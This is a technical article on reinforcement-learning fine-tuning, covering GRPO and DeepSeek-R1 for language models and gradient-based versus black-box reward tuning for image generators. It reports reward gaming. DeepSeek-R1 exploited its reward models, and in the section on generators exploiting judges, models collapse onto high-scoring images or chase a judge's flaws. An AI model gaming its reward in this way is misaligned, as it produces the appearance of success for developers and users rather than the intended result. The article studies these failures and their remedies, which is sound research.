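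Baselines of this kind don't remove the noise that comes from a rollout's length. Suppose a rollout consists of 10,000 coin tosses, each with its own parameter and p = 0.5, and only the first toss decides the reward. With a baseline of 0.5, the estimate for the first parameter is always 0.25. For every other parameter it is 0.25 or −0.25 at random, because each toss gets the same credit or blame for the outcome. The squared length of the signal is 0.0625 and that of the noise is about 625, so training has to average roughly 10,000 rollouts before the noise is as small as the signal. Language models have less of this noise because, after pre-training, most tokens are nearly certain given the text before them, and a nearly certain token has a score close to zero.

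### When almost every attempt fails

Suppose the pass rate on a question is p = 0.001 and the model makes eight attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8 per cent. Otherwise, all eight rewards are 0. If the baseline is the group's average reward, all eight advantages are then also 0, and the question contributes nothing to the update. With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 6.2 per cent, but this takes eight times the compute.

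A different baseline, such as the average reward over the whole batch, would at least make the failed solutions less likely, but their probability would move to other texts, nearly all of which are also wrong.

Very easy questions have the same problem, because at p = 0.999 nearly every group contains only correct solutions and the advantages are again 0. At p = 0.5, 99.2 per cent of groups contain both correct and incorrect solutions.

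For models that reason about images and text, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *MMR1* that the expected improvement from one small update on a question is at least proportional to the variance of its reward, p(1 − p). This variance is 0.25 at a pass rate of one half and about 0.001 at one in a thousand. Their proof assumes that the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the variance. This is a strong assumption, as the coin shows. Its slope is p(1 − p), so its squared slope is the square of the variance. The expected gain is therefore more than 60,000 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at one half, while the variance is only 250 times smaller.

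Leng and colleagues address this by choosing which questions to train on. Part of each batch consists of questions that the model sometimes answers correctly, with varied lines of reasoning, and the rest are drawn at random so that training still covers everything. The model periodically attempts all the questions again to update the pass rates, which requires extra rollouts. They report more stable training and better results on maths and logic benchmarks. The model still can't learn from questions it never solves, and the usual solution is to start with a model that already succeeds sometimes.

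### Comparing rollouts within a group

Before 2024, the standard way to get a baseline for a language model was to train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward, as in proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The critic is usually about as large as the model itself, and when the only reward comes at the end, it has to predict the outcome from a half-finished solution.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which removes the critic. For each question the model writes a group of solutions, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation:

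advantage = (reward − group average)/group standard deviation.

Every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight.

| Correct solutions | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Both steps depart slightly from the derivation above. The group average includes the solution's own reward, so the baseline depends on the sample. Gong and colleagues show that this shrinks the average estimate to (G − 1)/G of the true gradient, where G is the group size. For a group of eight, the factor is 7/8 for every question, so a slightly larger step size makes up for it. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the update more. It gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always fails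 or almost always solves, so the update no longer exactly follows the gradient of the average reward. Some later variants leave out the division.

GRPO also makes several updates from each batch of rollouts, so the model that learns from a solution may differ slightly from the one that wrote it. To correct for this, GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability when the model wrote it. Before the first update, the ratio is 1 and its gradient is the score, so the first update is the score-function estimate with a baseline. GRPO stops rewarding further changes to a token's probability once its ratio has moved too far from 1, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy.

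### DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues published the best-known demonstration, *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text, and trained it with GRPO on problems in maths, coding and logic. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer or for code that passed its tests, plus a reward for putting the reasoning in the required format. They gave the model no worked solutions at this stage, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

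Each update used 32 questions with 16 solutions each, and training took 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million solutions. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when the model answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer. Solutions also grew much longer, and the model began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although the reward did not directly score these changes.

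If every question had the base model's starting pass rate of 15.6 per cent, 93 per cent of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one success. At a pass rate of 0.1 per cent, only 1.6 per cent of groups would contain a success and so provide a training signal. Guo and colleagues attribute the base model's starting rate to pre-training on a great deal of mathematics and code, which meant it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to pick from.

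R1-Zero's output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, therefore also learned from example solutions and from reward models that judge general helpfulness. It scored 79.8 per cent on AIME. Guo and colleagues used the reward models for only the last 400 updates of the final stage, because longer training led the model to exploit them. They did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because the tests took so long to run, and they had no reliable checker for tasks such as writing.

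GRPO has been the usual starting point since then. These scores stopped being remarkable long ago, but DeepSeek-R1 remains one of the few large runs whose settings are public.

### Fewer rollouts for the same accuracy

Generating the rollouts takes most of the compute, so much of the research in 2026 is about getting a less noisy gradient from a fixed number of them. With a budget of 512 solutions, a developer can use 32 questions with 16 solutions each or 256 questions with two each. More solutions per question give better baselines but leave room for fewer questions, which makes the batch less representative.

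Gong and colleagues worked out the best split for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. With N solutions in total and G per question, the expected squared error of the gradient estimate is

c₁G/N + c₂/N + c₃/(N(G − 1)).

Here c₁ measures how much the gradient differs between questions, c₂ how much it differs between solutions to the same question, and c₃ the extra noise from estimating the baseline with the other solutions in the group. The error is smallest at G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁). If c₃ is 49 times c₁, the best group size is 8. Without the c₂ term, which doesn't depend on G, the error is 15c₁/N at that size, about 19c₁/N for groups of 16, and 51c₁/N for groups of two.

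The ratio changes during training and between tasks, so they estimate it from a small pilot sample every 50 updates or so. When c₁ is small, a slight error in it causes a large error in the estimated group size, so they add a penalty for uncertain estimates. Models trained this way did better on maths and coding tasks than models trained with fixed group sizes, with a modest increase in training time.

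Sampling a group of solutions to each question is useful only because the group supplies the baseline. Choi and colleagues proved that if a good baseline comes from another source, the gradient estimate has the lowest variance for a fixed number of solutions when each solution answers a different question. In their measurements on a seven-billion-parameter model, eight solutions per question gave a noisier gradient than one per question for the same total number of solutions, and the gap was wider when the questions came from several subjects.

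So the problem becomes predicting the pass rate cheaply. Several groups have tried:

- Choi and colleagues read it from the model itself. A small linear predictor takes the network's internal activations and its uncertainty about each token, and estimates how often the model would solve the question. Using a solution's own activations would bias the gradient, so the model writes two solutions and each one's baseline comes from the other. The predictor was about as accurate as a full-sized critic. On questions from six subjects, the method beat a strong GRPO variant that used groups of eight and the same compute.
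- Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, use one solution per question and take the baseline from a weighted average of the rewards on other questions in the batch. The squared error of the estimated pass rate was 69 per cent lower than with a plain batch average, and lower than with groups of eight. However, the weights depend on a first estimate for each question, which comes from solutions that the starting model wrote before training, so some of the cost has only moved.
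- Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Advantage Estimation*, look back in time. When a question comes up again, its rewards from earlier updates still say something about the current pass rate, and recent ones say more. In a test with a single training question, this did about as well as knowing the true pass rate.

Noise also limits the step size. In *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Melo, Abate and Gal (2025) found that GRPO collapsed when they trained with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than usual. Their method uses only the network's last layer to estimate how sharply the objective curves for each token, then drops the tokens that would make an update unstable, typically fewer than 8 per cent of all tokens. With this method, training stayed stable and needed up to 30 times fewer samples than GRPO at its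 usual settings.

Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026), in *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*, proved in October that, under certain conditions, any method needs on the order of 1/ε² rollouts to bring the average reward within ε of the best possible. They also proved that a class of policy-gradient methods reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the length of the task. These methods reuse earlier gradients and reweight old rollouts by how likely the current model is to produce them. Earlier methods that used only gradients needed on the order of 1/ε³ or 1/ε^2.5 rollouts, so cutting the error to a tenth took up to 1,000 times as many rollouts, compared with about 100 times as many for the new methods.

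The main condition is that a small gradient means a nearly optimal reward, and the coin shows why this is demanding for language models. At p = 0.001, the reward is 0.999 below the best possible, but the slope is only 0.001. The theorem allows for such cases through a constant, which would have to be at least 1,000 here, and the 1/ε² leaves that constant out. The result therefore describes how fast the last errors shrink, but gives little information about a model that almost never succeeds.

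### What gradient still passes through attention

GRPO's success puzzled some researchers. It gives every token of a long solution the same credit, and in classical reinforcement learning, methods without a critic tend to struggle when a reward depends on a long chain of decisions. In May 2026, Asadulaev and colleagues proposed an explanation they call the value-gradient hypothesis.

Language models use attention, in which the computation at each position draws on the internal activations at all earlier positions. During the backward pass, the gradient of a late token's log-probability flows through attention to the earlier activations. An update therefore makes each token of a correct solution more likely in its place and also adjusts the early computation so that later tokens become more likely. Sampling blocks the gradient along a different path, in which a change in the early activations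 would have led the model to write a different token, changing everything after it.

The hypothesis is that the slope arriving at the early activations approximates the value gradient, meaning the slope of the expected future reward with respect to those activations. In that case the backward pass would do some of a critic's work. Asadulaev and colleagues prove that this holds on average for an idealised model with four properties:

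- Every step from the activations to the reward is differentiable.
- The model acts by adding random noise to a continuous output, where a real language model draws from a list of tokens.
- Training treats the advantages as fixed numbers.
- The limit on the probability ratio isn't active.

For real models, they bound the error that the blocked route causes at each step by a constant times √(H/log V), where H is the entropy of the next token, a measure of how uncertain the model is, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the model is nearly certain of the next token, a small change wouldn't have altered that token, so the error is small.

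Their experiment used 20 snapshots of a one-billion-parameter model from different stages of pre-training. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. They used the strength of the signal and the room left for improvement to predict how much each snapshot would gain from GRPO. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was about 0.60, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Combined with the snapshot's starting reward, the prediction had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the final reward.

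This supports the idea only weakly. The reward was the probability of the correct label, which is differentiable, unlike a checker's verdict. The answer was also one token long, while the puzzle concerns thousands of tokens. Asadulaev and colleagues call the setup partly toy-like. There is also a tension in the bound, because a model that is certain of every token writes the same solution each time, so all the advantages are 0.

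The score-function estimate doesn't depend on any of this. It treats the sampled tokens as fixed and is still correct on average, so training doesn't have to make up for anything missing from it. Gradients do flow through attention, but they are gradients of log-probabilities, and the information about success comes entirely from the reward. The hypothesis may help explain why the estimate is less noisy in practice than the coin-toss example suggests.

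### One bit per rollout

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, measured in bits how much a model can learn from a reward that is either 0 or 1. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of existing text and is then given the right one. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes at most 16 bits or so. A trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of training. In reinforcement learning with a checker, the model generates an entire solution and then receives a right-or-wrong result, which provides at most 1 bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token solution, and a millionth of a bit per token for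 a million-token one. Overall, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training.

A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model's pass rate is one half. At a pass rate of p = 0.001, the same vanishing signal shows up as an average of about 0.011 bits per verdict, so gaining one bit takes nearly 90 rollouts.

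The roughly 5.3 million correctness verdicts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero carried at most one bit each, or about two thirds of a megabyte in total. By comparison, the 14.8 trillion tokens that its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was pretrained on carried about 44 trillion bits, assuming 3 bits per token. Even so, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training on the verdicts.

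That comparison supports the most important reply to Ord, which he anticipated, namely that some bits are more useful than others. The 3 bits per token include the exact wording of hasty comments on web forums, which hardly anyone needs, while knowing whether a proof works is nearly always useful. Guo and colleagues concluded that the pre-trained model already had much of the ability. On this view, training on the verdicts mainly selected among things the model could already do, which takes far less information than learning from nothing. Ord also stresses that his figures are upper limits, and that a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning.

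Comments on a related blog post by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel help show where the information is lost. Suppose a model chooses among three answers, to which it gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Seeing the right answer provides 1.49 bits of information on average, while learning only whether its own guess was right provides 0.91. With two possible answers, both kinds of feedback provide the same information, because learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer. So verdicts are useful feedback on short answers. The factor of thousands comes from waiting 10,000 tokens for each verdict.

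A baseline helps training use the information in the checker's verdicts, but it doesn't add any, because the checker returns the same verdict with or without one. In the coin example, a failure carried as much information as a success, but without a baseline it caused no update.

Finer feedback can carry more information. If a program that passes 7 of 10 tests earns 0.7, the score has 11 possible values and carries up to 3.5 bits. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that scores every step of a solution, so that each token's advantage depends only on the steps from that point on. Asadulaev and colleagues note that DeepSeek got better results with continuous rewards for its V4 model. One of Patel's readers pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned to imitate the full list of move probabilities from its own search and so received hundreds of bits per game. Ord doubts that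 a model could extract more than a few useful bits from partial credit. Even 100 bits for a solution of 10,000 tokens would be 0.01 bits per token, 300 times less than in pre-training. Scoring each step also requires a reliable checker.

The last reply is that results have kept improving. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published charts that raising AIME accuracy from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 100 times more compute when answering questions, or about 10,000 times more for reinforcement learning. The early gains added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning had been such a small part of it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, making it ten times larger multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025 Ord made a checkable forecast that there would be perhaps another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before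 further scaling greatly increased total training compute.

A year later, progress in mathematics hasn't slowed. Anthropic's Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, has produced a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Gong and colleagues mention it in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* and cite the organisations that maintain the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library. The proof is hard to reconcile with Ord's suggestion that developers might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. It doesn't refute his bit count, though, because companies rarely publish how much of a gain comes from reinforcement learning, larger pre-training or longer thinking, and Ord expected longer thinking to continue. He also predicted that the shortage of information would show up as a lack of breadth, with deep skill in the areas that developers train on and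 fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. Mathematics is a poor place to look for that, because its answers are easy to check.

His extrapolation also assumes that the training method stays the same. Melo and colleagues measured a thirtyfold saving on standard maths benchmarks. If similar savings carry over to the largest models, they would be equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in compute, but nobody has published a comparable figure for a frontier model.

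## Image generators tuned to a learned judge: training with and without the reward's gradient

Gradients can't pass through a language model's sampled tokens or through the checker. An image generator works with continuous numbers, so a small change in its parameters produces a slightly different image. If the reward comes from a neural network, it also has a gradient with respect to every pixel. A developer can then either differentiate the reward or treat it as a black box that returns a score. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same choice for flow models in general, where training can either differentiate through the steps that produce an output or estimate a policy gradient from the probabilities of sampled outputs.

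### From noise to an image in small steps

These generators start from random noise and turn it into an image step by step. Most recent ones use flow matching, which trains a network on straight lines between real images and noise. If x₀ is an image and x₁ is noise of the same size, the point at time t on the line between them is

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁,

and the velocity along the line is x₁ − x₀. The network receives xₜ, t and a text prompt, and learns to predict the velocity by minimising the squared error.

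If a pixel's value is 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise, its velocity is −1.2 and its value halfway along the line is 0.2. To generate an image, the software starts from fresh noise at t = 1 and repeatedly moves a short way against the predicted velocity. With four steps and perfect predictions, the pixel goes from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Real predictions change along the way, because many different images could have produced the same noisy point, so generators usually take 25 to 50 steps. Older diffusion models predict the noise instead of the velocity, but they also build an image through many small updates.

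The squared error is smooth, so its gradient is available throughout training. But this training teaches the network to imitate its training images, including the dull ones, while users want attractive images that match the prompt.

### A judge with a slope

A person's opinion of an image provides no gradient, because nobody can tell how much more they would like the image if one pixel were slightly redder. Developers therefore collect opinions and train a network, the reward model, to predict them. The aesthetic predictor from LAION, a group that publishes open data sets, learned from 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Two other reward models, PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), learned from people's choices between two images for the same prompt.

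The usual way to learn from such choices is to give each image a score and set the predicted chance that a person prefers image A to image B to σ(s_A − s_B), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.7, the predicted chance is 62 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the cross-entropy on people's choices.

The trained reward model is a differentiable function of the pixels, so one backward pass gives the gradient of its score with respect to all of them. The score is a surrogate for human judgment, which has no useful gradient, much as the hinge loss is a surrogate for classification error. Unlike a calibrated loss, it has no theorem linking a higher score to the outcome people want. Its gradient describes how the network's prediction of people's opinions changes with the pixels, and that prediction is reliable only for images similar to the ones people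 rated.

### The pathwise gradient

Let v be the predicted velocity, θ the parameters and h the length of a step. The sampler computes

xᵢ₋₁ = xᵢ − h v(xᵢ, θ).

If the starting noise stays fixed, the finished image x₀ is an ordinary function of θ, and the chain rule applies all the way through. Let Dᵢ be the slope of xᵢ with respect to θ. It is zero for the starting noise, which doesn't depend on θ. Differentiating the sampler's formula gives

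Dᵢ₋₁ = (1 − h ∂v/∂x) Dᵢ − h ∂v/∂θ.

The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and the second adds the direct effect of the current one. The pathwise gradient is the slope of the reward with respect to the finished image, multiplied by D₀. For a real image, the slopes are matrices, and backpropagation computes the same product in reverse. If the reward has no jumps, the average of the pathwise gradient over many starting noises is the gradient of the average reward.

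For example, suppose an image is one pixel, the velocity is x − θ with θ = 0, and the sampler takes two steps of length 0.5. Starting from 2, the pixel moves to 1 and then to 0.5. Let the reward be −(x₀ − 1)², whose slope at 0.5 is 1. D, the derivative of the pixel with respect to θ, goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the pathwise gradient is 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. The second step contributes 0.5 of this, and the first contributes 0.25.

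A policy-gradient method would use only the reward's value, one number per image. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, and each pixel equals its own parameter plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward is minus the sum of the pixels' squared distances from 1. When all the parameters are 0, the true slope for each is 2. The pathwise estimate, which uses the reward's gradient, has a standard deviation of 0.2 for each slope from a single image, because each pixel gets its own slope.

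The score-function estimator instead multiplies each pixel's noise by the reward for the whole image, which also depends on the other 999 pixels. Even with the average reward as a baseline, the estimate's standard deviation is about 63. Training would have to average about 1,000 images to bring that down to the size of the gradient. The gap could be smaller in a real generator, where each parameter affects many pixels.

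### DRaFT against DDPO

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) applies policy gradients to image generators. Its samplers add a little noise at every step, so each step is a draw from a normal distribution whose centre the network computes. The probability of the finished image is intractable, but the probability of each step has a simple formula. The paper's method, DDPO, treats the steps as a chain of choices, like the tokens of a text, and applies the score-function estimator with the reward for the finished image.

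The reward does not have to be differentiable, so Black and colleagues could base it on the image's JPEG file size, its LAION aesthetic score, or the similarity between the prompt and a vision-language model's description of the image.

In the same year, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used the pathwise gradient in a method called DRaFT, described in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. They started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, and ran it for 50 steps. They froze its weights and trained a small set of added ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). On 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal, DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. DRaFT was more than 200 times faster, so it needed fewer than 250 queries to reach the same score.

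Clark and colleagues got the DDPO figures directly from its developers because the original code for this reward had a bug. The comparison shows how large the advantage can be, but it covers only one smooth judge and very simple prompts, so it doesn't establish the typical advantage.

Pathwise training also needs a reward with a usable gradient, which sometimes means changing the reward. Standard JPEG software isn't differentiable, for instance, so Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version and trained the generator to reduce the difference between each image and its compressed copy. This favours images that compress well, but it is a different objective from file size.

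### Why the last step beat all fifty

Differentiating through 50 steps normally requires storing the intermediate values from 50 runs of a large network. Clark and colleagues used checkpointing to fit the full gradient in memory, which took extra computation. Training with the full gradient still worked less well than training with a truncated one, which treats everything before the last K steps as constant. The table gives the average HPSv2 score on new prompts after 10,000 updates to increase that score.

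| Steps differentiated | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 0.270 |
| 50 | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |
| 1, averaged over extra noise | 0.354 |

The likely cause is the factor (1 − h ∂v/∂x) in the formula for D, which multiplies the effect of an early step once for every later step. In the one-pixel example this factor is 0.5, so the effects of early steps shrink. In a neural network it can exceed 1 in some directions, and the gradient then explodes over a long chain. Long physical simulations have the same problem.

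Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grew as K increased, and that beyond 30 steps it was nearly perpendicular to the one-step gradient. Capping its length at a very small value helped the 50-step run considerably but did not close the gap, and it made almost no difference to the one-step run.

The one-step gradient is biased. In the one-pixel example it has the right sign but is 0.5 instead of 0.75. Training with it can still change the whole image because every sampling step uses the same weights. Clark and colleagues tested this by applying the adapted weights only in the last part of sampling. The images changed substantially only when the weights were active for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps.

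They also reduced the variance of the one-step gradient. After generating an image, their best variant adds a little fresh noise, removes it with the network, and includes the reward's gradient for the resulting image. Doing this twice per image roughly doubled the learning speed with about 10 per cent more computation.

### FlowBP: choosing a shorter path for the gradient

More recent image generators are much larger, so storing every step's intermediate values for the backward pass is infeasible. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowBP, which first generates an image with gradients switched off, storing only the noisy image and velocity at each step. It then recomputes a few steps with gradients switched on and treats the stored velocities of the others as constants. Memory use therefore depends on the number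 of recomputed steps instead of the length of the chain.

Wang and colleagues describe earlier methods and their own by four design choices:

- **The image that the reward model scores.** ReFL, a method from 2023, scores a one-step guess at the finished image, made partway through sampling. Such guesses tend to be blurry, unlike the images people rated. When Wang and colleagues gave ReFL the real finished image instead, its score on the training reward rose from 0.3930 to 0.3993, and four other measures also improved.
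- **The steps that carry a gradient.** FlowBP's main settings use three to five of 25 steps, mostly late ones.
- **The weight of each step.** A method can use the sampler's own step lengths, or cover a long stretch of the path with a few velocities and a numerical integration rule.
- **The link between steps.** A method can cut the gradient between steps or let some of it flow back.

FlowBP-Sparse cuts every link and adds up the direct effects of the chosen steps. In the one-pixel example, with both steps active, this gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 instead of the true 0.75, because it leaves out how the last step shrinks the effect of the first. The gradient can't explode, because no derivatives are multiplied along the chain.

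FlowBP-Bridge lets the gradient cross one link and scales the part that crosses by a number α between 0 and 1. With two steps and α = 1, it recovers 0.75 exactly. With 25 steps it is still an approximation, and on the FLUX.1-dev image generator an intermediate α worked best because a high α brought back some of the instability.

FlowBP-Lagrange improves on an earlier method, LeapAlign, which replaces the sampler's path with two long jumps, each using a single velocity. LeapAlign's jumps can end far from the image the sampler produced, and in one run the reward collapsed when this happened. FlowBP-Lagrange fits a polynomial through several velocities per jump, so its jumps end closer to that image.

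The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters. All methods used HPSv2.1, a version of HPSv2, as the training reward. PickScore and ImageReward are other learned judges, and GenEval is a benchmark that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.302 | 22.59 | 1.01 | 63.3 |
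| ReFL | 0.393 | 23.69 | 1.39 | 65.9 |
| DRaFT, one step with extra noise | 0.390 | 23.63 | 1.39 | 68.3 |
| LeapAlign | 0.406 | 23.62 | 1.44 | 67.4 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.408 | 23.75 | 1.47 | 68.2 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.412 | 23.80 | 1.52 | 68.8 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.413 | 23.78 | 1.49 | 69.9 |

Most of the gain comes from using the reward's gradient at all, and the design of the path adds less. Training took only 300 updates with batches of 64 images. The best of the three variants depended on the generator and the measure. Wang and colleagues compared FlowBP only with other methods that differentiate the reward, and they didn't measure how varied the images remained.

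### Counting cups and spelling signs

If a prompt asks for six cups, an object detector can count the cups in the image. The count is a whole number, so a reward based on it is flat almost everywhere, like the error count of a classifier. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained on rewards of this kind in *Flow-GRPO*. For counting, the reward is 1 minus the relative error, so five cups instead of six gets 0.83. For text, it is 1 minus the share of characters that would need correcting, so a sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" gets 0.75.

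Flow-GRPO applies GRPO, which compares each sample's reward with the average of its group, to flow models. A flow model's sampler is deterministic once it has its starting noise, so its steps have no useful probabilities to adjust. At every step, Flow-GRPO removes slightly more of the estimated noise than the ordinary sampler and adds fresh random noise in its place. Each step is then a draw from a normal distribution, as in DDPO. In the ideal case, this change leaves the distribution of images at each noise level the same. Training uses ten steps per image to save computation, and the finished model uses the usual 40.

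Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63 to 95 per cent, and its accuracy at rendering text from 59 to 92 per cent. FLUX.1-dev also started at 63 per cent on GenEval but reached only 70 after training with FlowBP. However, Flow-GRPO trained on GenEval's own scoring rules, with prompts from the same templates as the test prompts, while FlowBP trained on a judge of general appeal. The gap therefore doesn't show that policy gradients are better at optimising. With FlowBP-Lagrange, the score for counting rose by only 1.6 points. The black-box method has an advantage here because it can train on the count itself.

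An object detector's confidence has a gradient, and Clark and colleagues used it to train an image generator to fill bowls of fruit with strawberries. However, maximizing total confidence favors more strawberries, so a prompt for exactly six would need a different surrogate.

Since 2025, researchers have made training without the reward's gradient much faster. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO. MixGRPO adds randomness only within a moving window of steps, and its fastest version cuts training time by 71 per cent. Advantage weighted matching uses the ordinary flow-matching loss, weights each generated image by its advantage, and trains 24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO.

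DiffusionNFT, which trains the model towards high-scoring images and away from low-scoring ones, is 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. It raised GenEval accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 24 to 98 per cent in 1,000 updates. The starting figure is far below the 63 per cent that Liu, Liu and colleagues measured for the same model, so the two setups differ and the size of the gain is misleading. None of these speed-ups was measured against DDPO, so they can't be compared with DRaFT's factor of 200, but that factor is a poor guide to today's gap between training with and without the reward's gradient.

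The two approaches can also be combined. Euphonium, another method in the survey, adds the reward's gradient to each sampling step to produce better images, then trains with GRPO. It converged 1.66 times faster on video generation.

### When the generator exploits the judge

In the DRaFT runs on the aesthetic score, the images improved at first, but then the model collapsed and produced nearly the same high-scoring image each time. The objective encourages this because it is an average reward, with no term for variety. If one image scores 8.0 and every other image 7.9, the generator with the highest average reward produces only the first one. The aesthetic predictor's score also doesn't depend on the prompt.

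Other rewards caused different problems. Models that Clark and colleagues trained on human preferences sometimes drew detailed pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Training a model to make images that compress badly eventually led it to draw an octopus with more than eight arms.

Gains on one judge also carried over only partly to another. DRaFT training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.084, while the same training on PickScore raised it by 0.018, about a fifth as much. Some of that gap may reflect differences in taste between the people whose choices were used to train the two judges.

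An exact gradient will probably find a judge's flaws quickly. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. If the score's slope with respect to each number has a magnitude of 0.01, changing every number by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score adds about 7.9 to it, although nobody would see the difference in the image. Changing each number by the same amount in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.009. A generator can't adjust every pixel independently, so this example exaggerates the danger, but the gradient does point towards whatever raises the score, whether or not people care about it.

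Clark and colleagues deliberately demonstrated the effect by training a generator so that an image classifier would label its pictures of mice as cats. The resulting animals kept the shape of a mouse but had the texture of cat fur, which showed how much the classifier relied on texture.

But methods that use only a judge's scores exploit judges too. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the variety of the images collapsed. In *UniGRPO*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that without such a penalty, the reward on held-out prompts rose and then fell, and the images became oversaturated.

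*UniGRPO* also contains the closest thing to a direct test of training with and without the reward's gradient. From the same starting model and with the same differentiable reward model, Liu, Ye and colleagues compared ReFL, which uses the gradient, with Flow-GRPO, which doesn't. Another model scored how well the images matched their prompts, giving the starting model 0.749, ReFL 0.779 and Flow-GRPO 0.811. On GenEval the scores were 0.83, 0.85 and 0.88, in the same order. When the model wrote out its reasoning before drawing, the gap in prompt matching was smaller, with ReFL at 0.812 and Flow-GRPO at 0.821.

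This is evidence against the idea that training with the reward's gradient always works better, but we can learn little from it about exploitation. ReFL is an old method that scores a guess at the final image, a weakness that FlowBP corrects. Some of the researchers had also developed Flow-GRPO.

Training with the reward's gradient raises the judge's score with far fewer images than training without it, so a model can also collapse after fewer images. None of these comparisons stopped both methods at the same judge score and asked people to rate the images, so they can't show whether using the gradient does more harm for each point gained.

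### Remedies

The most common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Flow-GRPO bases this penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the steps have changed. With a well-chosen penalty, Liu, Liu and colleagues kept image quality and reached the same high reward as without one, but training took longer.

The penalty is uneven, though. From their formulas, its weight on a given change in velocity is proportional to (1 − t)/t, which is 9 at t = 0.1 and 0.11 at t = 0.9. A change at t = 0.1, near the end of sampling, is penalised 81 times as heavily as the same change at t = 0.9, near the start, when the image is mostly noise and its layout takes shape. In *UniGRPO*, grid-like artefacts still appeared within 250 updates under this kind of penalty. Liu, Ye and colleagues replaced it with the plain squared difference between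 the new and original velocities, which weights all steps equally. Training was then stable, and the images kept realistic textures.

Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to train a model on HPSv2, then multiplied the added weights by a number below 1, which moves the model part of the way back to the original. At comparable HPSv2 scores, this simple method gave better PickScore results than a KL penalty or stopping early. They also tried to prevent the collapse itself, with little success. Randomly switching off up to 95 per cent of the aesthetic predictor's units during training didn't help. A bonus for differences between images increased variety, but it lowered aesthetic scores and made the pictures overly stylised.

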